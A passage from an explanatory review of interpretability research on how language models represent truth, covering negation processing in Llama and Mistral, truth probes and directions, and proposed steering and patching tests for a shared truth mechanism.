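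Ravfogel and colleagues also tested some predictions on Llama-3-8B. The probability of a correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, and adding a difference-of-means truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise it. These results fit the way the small model uses truth, but don't show that Llama computes it by the same cancellation. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as probably one of several. They trained small transformers on ordinary English sentences about one relation at a time, such as where people work, and left generalization between relations to later work. We therefore don't yet know whether a model checks different kinds of fact by one shared computation.

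### How models compute "not"

Negation should need an extra step, since a model can't evaluate "Beijing is not in China" just by checking whether the names match. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, traced this step in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They considered two ways a model could complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It could start with animals in general and suppress the amphibians, or construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes answers such as "mammal".

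Their evidence suggests that models do both but rely more on construction. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a classifier could use the activation at that word to tell almost perfectly whether the prompt contained a negation. In Llama, attention heads around layer 14 then pass the result to the end of the prompt. When the researchers prevented the last token from drawing information from the rest of the prompt in these layers, accuracy dropped sharply.

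Zhou and colleagues converted the attention output into scores for every token in the vocabulary to see what the heads were passing on. For "not gas", the output promoted "solid". In more than 80% of the examples, at least one layer had a word related to the negated phrase among its ten most promoted tokens. In more than 30%, a word related to the original concept was among the most suppressed. These percentages are approximate because the researchers used a language model to identify related words.

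Other attention heads make wrong answers more likely. In Llama's later layers, they promoted words that go with the concept regardless of "not", such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". Llama answered 95.2% of the plain prompts correctly but only 50.5% of the negated ones, even though inserting "not" shifted its preference in the right direction 97.4% of the time. Disabling attention from a suitable layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8%.

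This competition resembles the one between truth and association in the activations for plain and negated statements. Zhou and colleagues studied how models complete sentences rather than how they judge them, so their results don't establish which components write to a truth direction. But the results suggest that a negated statement requires steps that a plain one doesn't. If the model's judgments of both kinds of statement lie along one general truth direction, the two settings would share only part of the computation that produces those judgments.

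In the chat version of the same Llama model, Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes trained on plain statements ranked negated ones backwards up to layer 10 but correctly in the middle layers. The heads around layer 14 are close to where this change occurs, which also suggests that they may contribute to it. Disabling them and applying the same probes to later layers would test this.

### Tests for a shared mechanism

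Two directions can agree because of a correlated feature, so researchers have to rule this out before they can show that two settings share a mechanism. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) does this for emotions in a speech model. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion directions came from using the same ten speakers for both, so the researchers extracted one direction from half of the speakers and the other from the rest. The cosine between two anger directions was then 0.65, barely more than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. A cosine of 0.65 would be far above chance in a typical model, but most of this similarity was not specific to anger.

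The equivalent for truth is to use different topics, templates and sentence lengths in the two datasets, and to include statements that would be mislabeled if judged by the suspected feature. Researchers can also extract directions for unrelated concepts from the same texts. If these agree across settings as closely as the truth directions do, the agreement isn't specific to truth.

The next step is to intervene in one setting with a direction found in another. If the two settings share a mechanism, adding the direction from number comparisons should change judgements about cities roughly as much as adding the cities direction does, and much more than adding random vectors of the same length. The reverse should also hold, and it needs a separate test because transfer is often stronger one way than the other.

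Copying only the value along the shared direction is more precise than adding a whole vector. Researchers can take this value from the activation for a true number comparison and put it into the activation for a false statement about a city, leaving the components orthogonal to the direction unchanged. If the model uses the value the same way in both settings, it should now label the city statement true. Its later outputs should also change as they do after a statement that is actually true, for example in how likely it is to label the next sentence true. A vector that only promotes the word "TRUE" would probably not produce these later changes.

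To find out where the value comes from, researchers can use the fact that every layer adds its output to the residual stream. The value of an activation h along a direction u is therefore a sum of contributions:

uᵀh = uᵀe + uᵀc₁ + uᵀc₂ + …

where e is the vector for the token itself and c₁, c₂ and so on are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward components up to that layer. Calculating this sum for each dataset reveals whether the same components push true statements up and false ones down. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) studies such contributions in small language models. At the layer where truth was easiest to read, attention contributed more than the feed-forward network did, and one layer later the feed-forward network pushed against the truth direction.

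Finding the same components in both settings is not enough to show a shared mechanism, because some components take part in almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits that models use for tasks as different as addition and science questions. The shared components were mostly whole feed-forward networks, while attention heads were mostly task-specific. Each layer has only one feed-forward network, with thousands of neurons that can do different jobs, so a model could easily use the same network for two truth datasets but compute different things. A shared attention head is better evidence, but it might still carry different information in each setting.

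Researchers can also test this by copying a head's output on a true number comparison into the model's run on a false statement about a city. If the head does the same job in both settings, the copied output should raise the value along the truth direction about as much as output copied from a true statement about another city.
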